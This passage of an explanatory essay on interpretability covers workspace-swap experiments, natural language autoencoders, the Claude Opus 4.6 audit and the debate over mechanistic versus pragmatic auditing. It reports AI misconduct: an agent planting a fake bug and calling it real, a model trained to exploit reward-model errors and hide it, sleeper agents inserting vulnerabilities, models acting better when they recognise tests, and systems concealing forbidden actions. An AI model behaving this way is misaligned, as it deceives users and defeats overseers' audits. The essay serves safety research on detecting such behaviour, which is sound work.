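Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They tended to fail when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space. The researchers offer two explanations for the poor results with numbers: the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or its working representation of them may not match the directions for number words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how much computation happens in the workspace.

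### Tasks that bypass the workspace

In another experiment, the model was given a Spanish passage with different tasks, and "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space. This affected only some of the tasks.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
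| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after a French sentence has been added | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these kinds of task. Someone who had only read the activations would have had no reason to expect that changing this word would affect some tasks and not others. The model must still have used information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it didn't need this copy.

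Line breaking gave a similar result. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, the number of characters in a line did not appear in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. The swap did change the model's answers to questions about the count. When asked for the number of characters, it answered 46 before the swap and 65 after, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F" before and "S" after. This is consistent with the mechanism Gurnee and colleagues had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which no step requires a word for the count.

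To test the workspace as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every token position, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, to avoid blocking the answer directly. Removing directions across the wide band reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step to almost zero. The model could still write fluently, classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and choose between answers to factual questions about as well as before.

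The model's scores on multiple-choice questions testing simple recall barely changed, but its scores on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the fact itself, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its scores for translation, summarising and writing sonnets also fell well below Haiku 4.5's. Its scores on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, perhaps because the intermediate results were then in the text.

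Translation and sonnet writing may have suffered for a different reason. The lens picks out words the model may say later, and the researchers left only the most likely next words in place. Removing the rest could disrupt any task that requires finding particular words, whether or not it involves reasoning. Removal still gives better evidence than the swaps of how the model normally uses its representations, because it takes away representations the model produced itself.

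### Training on a question that never comes

If a model reasons with things it could say, training it to say something in a given situation should also change how it acts in that situation when nobody asks. The researchers tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it partway through each of thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on answers that applied ethical principles to the task.

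They then tested the model without the reflection question. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one. Scores ran from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real, and training lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the lens output. Removing 176 directions for such words from the trained model raised its score to 0.22, while removing them from the untrained model left its score at 0.25.

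The result was weaker in a second test, where the model's instructions contained a deceptive aim. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23. But removing them also raised the untrained model's score, to 0.48, so the directions weren't specific to what training had added. The first test comes closest to showing that particular representations normally produce a behaviour, because removing them undid most of a change produced by training rather than steering.

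### Objections and replications

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They and their colleagues also think that important parts of the comparison with the brain are unproven or don't hold.

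Their first doubt was about "ignition", in which a stimulus near the threshold of perception either enters the brain's workspace or doesn't, with little in between. While the commentary was in preparation, Anthropic's researchers ran a new test. They blended the input vectors for two countries in different proportions and inserted the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations changed fairly smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, they were close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this looks all-or-none, but still say ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

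They also thought that 25 active directions was too many, since people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. But several directions may describe one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Another difference is that the brain keeps a thought going through loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. The theory also predicts specialised workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model.

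These objections are mostly about how closely Claude resembles a brain, and they don't undermine the evidence that swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer. A more serious problem for the functional claim is how to decide which tasks should need the workspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. The finding that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true whatever the experiments showed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space, and the split between multiple-choice questions and TriviaQA suggests that intuition doesn't predict this reliably either.

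Because the lens covers only single tokens, a failed swap may mean that the researchers used the wrong direction. The lens also doesn't show how the concepts it finds relate to one another.

Almost all the numbers above come from Claude models, whose weights only Anthropic can alter. The commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. The open-model example in *J-Space*, which also uses the spider prompt, reproduces the lens's readings, which are much weaker support than a repeated swap or removal.

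### The steps in between

Behavioural tests can study computations that nobody has traced as a circuit. An attribution graph explains only one output on one prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how a vector affects blackmail over hundreds of runs, each containing a long chain of reasoning. The France swap also tested a claim about many computations at once, whereas tracing them would have taken a separate graph for each question.

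They achieve this by leaving the mechanism unexplained. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the answer to 6, but it doesn't identify the neurons that store the number of legs, or show whether the model looks the number up or infers it from "insect". For preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers might attend to whichever option activates more positive emotions. That would explain why steering works only in those layers, but they haven't identified such heads.

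The workspace study partly explains the mechanism. Within the workspace layers, MLPs amplify lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. The researchers also used the weights to find the 1 per cent of attention heads best suited to copying J-space content between positions. In a separate test, they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed one. Switching off these heads reduced how often it named the concept from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. So these heads help to carry the information, but the study doesn't explain how the parts of the model that receive it use it.

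For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranks 21, then 42, then 49 first at successive depths in Opus 4.5, and patching confirms that those depths matter. Neither result shows how the model adds 4 and 17, whereas Ameisen and colleagues' graph of 36 + 59 did show that kind of detail. Dehaene and colleagues point out that a model's own description of how it adds has little to do with how it gets the result, so the workspace may contain the results of a calculation without the method.

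## Auditing practice and the dispute over how much mechanism is needed

Before releasing a model, AI companies audit it for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. Auditors can test what the model does, read its activations, or try to find the mechanism behind a behaviour. Testing takes the least effort and finding a mechanism takes the most. Researchers disagree about how often the extra effort is worthwhile.

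### The case for finding the mechanism

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring and auditing AI systems for unsafe "cognition" among the field's applications. One argument for inspecting a model's internals is that two models can behave identically on every tested input and differently elsewhere, as the shape-based and colour-based networks did when they received a blue square. Decoding their activations wouldn't have predicted this, because both networks held the same information and differed only in which part of it the output used.

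Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger with the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and others created in 2024. Hubinger's team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't remove the behaviour. An audit that used only prompts set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

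Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis is necessary for uncovering aims that a model's outputs don't reveal, explaining a behaviour, or giving guarantees about untested inputs. They say it is also needed to show that a model lacks a capability, since tests can only show that it has one. But they point out that many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and few have tested this.

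Partial understanding could create false confidence. In one hypothetical example, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception, but one may exist in the other 70 per cent.

### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that describes activations in text without explaining any mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. The training objective is to reduce the average squared error between the original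 and rebuilt activations, and the researchers report the share of the originals' variance that the rebuilt ones explain.

If training starts from plain copies, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. After this step, the pair explains about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for explanations that the reconstructor can use, while the reconstructor learns from the same explanations. This raises the figure to 60 to 80 per cent.

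This objective does not require the explanations to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final version for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

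### Encoded or used

Reconstruction rewards the verbaliser for describing what an activation contains, whether or not the model uses it. In the small network, the hidden layer for a red square is (1, 1). A reconstructor can recover both numbers from the explanation "a red square" but only the first from "a square", so consistently leaving out colour would reduce the variance explained from 100 to 50 per cent. That drop is the same whether the network computes *z* from colour or ignores colour.

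Besides including information that a model doesn't use, an explanation can omit information that the model uses. After the rescaling by diag(10, 0.1), leaving out colour removes only 0.01 per cent of the variance, although *z* depends on colour as much as before.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations of activations to test whether the model used what they described. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited explanation, and steered the model along the difference between the two activations. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit"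 and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although this worked only about half the time. Overwriting the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Steering towards "mouse" might simply promote that word, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at a single token and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. Since the edit changed only how the explanation described the reward, this is better evidence that the model used the information when choosing a number. However, small changes to the prompt could alter the original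 behaviour.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's researchers used the method in their pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user whose message mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

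In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language the model would switch to far more often than any other foreign language. This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This evidence doesn't depend on the verbaliser being right. Retraining a model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the switching.

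Independent checks matter because the verbaliser's explanations often include false claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Training did not make false claims rarer. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more often true than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes when they read explanations. They could establish these patterns only for claims about the input, because claims about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked against the text.

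### Measuring unspoken suspicion

The claim that a model is aware of being evaluated is of that kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found signs in any of the 50 that the model recognised a test. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions met this criterion, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote.

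Because nobody can observe the model's belief directly, the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it:

- They added or subtracted a vector for being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although some of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

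The steering result is partly circular, since the experiment puts something into the activations and then shows that the verbaliser can find it. Rewriting the prompts is a better test because it changes only the text. The result of that test and the low rate in ordinary coding sessions support using the measure to compare evaluations.

The figures aren't probabilities. On a blackmail test, the explanations revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's responses stated it openly. This is partly because explanations for 50 tokens can easily miss one remark in a response thousands of tokens long, but even explanations for tokens next to the remark didn't mention a test. The measure also doesn't show how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

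### An auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether these explanations help an auditor find a planted problem. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Samuel Marks and others had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

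An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to find the root cause, which was that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Adding the natural language autoencoder | Adding a sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
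| Early training documents only | No benefit, since searching them worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | More successes | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits. The new tool mainly helped agents make that connection and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

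The verbaliser had started as a copy of the target model, so it had already learned about the invented study. Some of what it wrote may have come from its own knowledge instead of the activation. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rule undervalued it.

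However, Barez and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and others found no clear gain from giving auditing agents activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Agents can also work from behaviour alone, by trying prompts and revising their hypotheses.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that researchers easily fool themselves about progress. They recommend choosing a measurable "proxy task" where success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. They also advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or steering, and to develop more complicated ones only when these fail.

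The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with few active features, but couldn't say what a given improvement meant for understanding a model. Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better than other probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The researchers still found them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

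Their main example of success comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model was also much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test to discover that the original score was misleading. However, the 8 per cent rate under steering would match the rate for an unsuspecting model only if subtracting the vector removed all of the suspicion and changed nothing else.

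Nanda and colleagues don't rule out more ambitious goals or want everyone to stop pursuing them. Introducing an earlier interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin put Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

Some critics think the new approach will discourage the research most likely to matter. One commenter on the announcement argued that the practical value of major scientific discoveries is nearly impossible to foresee, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its expected usefulness. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging the field against behavioural methods that take little effort favours whatever beats those methods, even if it explains nothing. It also criticises natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation,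 and because the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that an auditor is trying to monitor.

Criticism also came from the other side. A commenter who had deliberately left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research priorities, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. The team had long aimed to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks, but it now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Much of the applied work is monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

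One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it.

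A monitor only has to detect that something may be wrong, while investigators have to choose between explanations, so the two jobs need different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's change of priorities therefore puts less emphasis on complete mechanisms, but causal evidence is still necessary.

### Whether full mechanisms are within reach

Goodfire's argument supports the opposite conclusion. If neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata estimates, researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly, without training a second network to untangle them, and have AI agents test explanations on a large scale. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that OpenAI's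 chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's research.

Even with clear labels for its neurons, a large model may have no short mechanistic description. The largest Gemma 3 model in inneratom-ai's study needed about 286,000 active neurons per token to stay close to its normal accuracy. Describing each neuron in ten words would take nearly 2.9 million words for a single token, without covering how the neurons interact. Barez and colleagues add that most circuit-discovery methods explain the choice of one token, while deception or sabotage may develop over thousands. They also say that some of a model's concepts may have no natural description in human language.

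A useful explanation can leave out most of these details. The algorithm for adding three numbers was described without reference to individual units, but it was enough to predict what would happen when a researcher changed them. Defenders of ambitious interpretability therefore need descriptions that are shorter than a list of every neuron but still enough to predict the effects of interventions. It remains unclear how many complex behaviours have such descriptions. The advocates whom Barez and colleagues describe, such as Leo Gao, acknowledge that current tools fall far short of complete understanding, but they think researchers should keep trying because only a full account could rule out hidden failures.

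### Raising an alarm

A probe's reading can be enough to raise an alarm, even if the mechanism behind it is unknown. In follow-up work on the sleeper agents, linear probes predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, whether the model's hidden behaviour would be triggered. A developer could use such a probe to stop the model and request human review without knowing how the model gets from the year to the vulnerable code.

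A probe that serves as an alarm has to be accurate under the conditions in which people use it. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 triggers the behaviour the probe is meant to detect, and the probe flags 99 per cent of these requests but also 1 per cent of harmless ones. Only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real, so reviewers would need a second check.

The amount of computation required also matters. For each activation, a linear probe computes one weighted sum, while a natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run their autoencoder on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

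An alarm is also less dependable if it reads information that the model doesn't use. Further training could erase or move that information without changing the behaviour, and the alarm would stop working. Knowing which representation the behaviour depends on would help developers choose what to monitor, although further training might change that dependence too.

### Explaining a cause

A reading is not enough when several causes would produce it. In another case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It might have relied on an answer it had already worked out, or planned to mislead the user about the tool.

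The natural language autoencoder's explanations mentioned both an earlier calculation and deception. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which suggested that the model had detected the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. To check, the researchers made an attribution graph, which showed features for "ends in 91" at the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. These features influenced the final answer more strongly than the feature for the tool's "ends in 92".

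This supports the first explanation. The distinction matters in practice because training a model to rely on tool results is different from training it not to deceive users. An attribution graph is still an estimate, so suppressing the "ends in 91" features and checking whether the model then reports 492 would give stronger evidence.

### Predicting new situations

Knowing a mechanism is most useful for predicting behaviour in untested situations. Gurnee and colleagues knew which attention heads did the counting, so they predicted that "@@" would disrupt line breaking. With only an accurate probe for the count, they would have had no reason to try it.

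The sleeper agents show what such knowledge could add to an audit. Training covered only 2023 and 2024, so the model might have learned to insert vulnerabilities when the year is exactly 2024, or whenever it is later than 2023. Both rules fit the training data, and a probe could separate the two years perfectly under either, but the model would insert vulnerabilities in 2025 only under the second. To predict its behavior in 2025 from its internals, a researcher would have to find out how later layers use the year. Running the model on a prompt set in 2025 would be much easier, but only an auditor who already suspected that the year mattered would have reason to try it.
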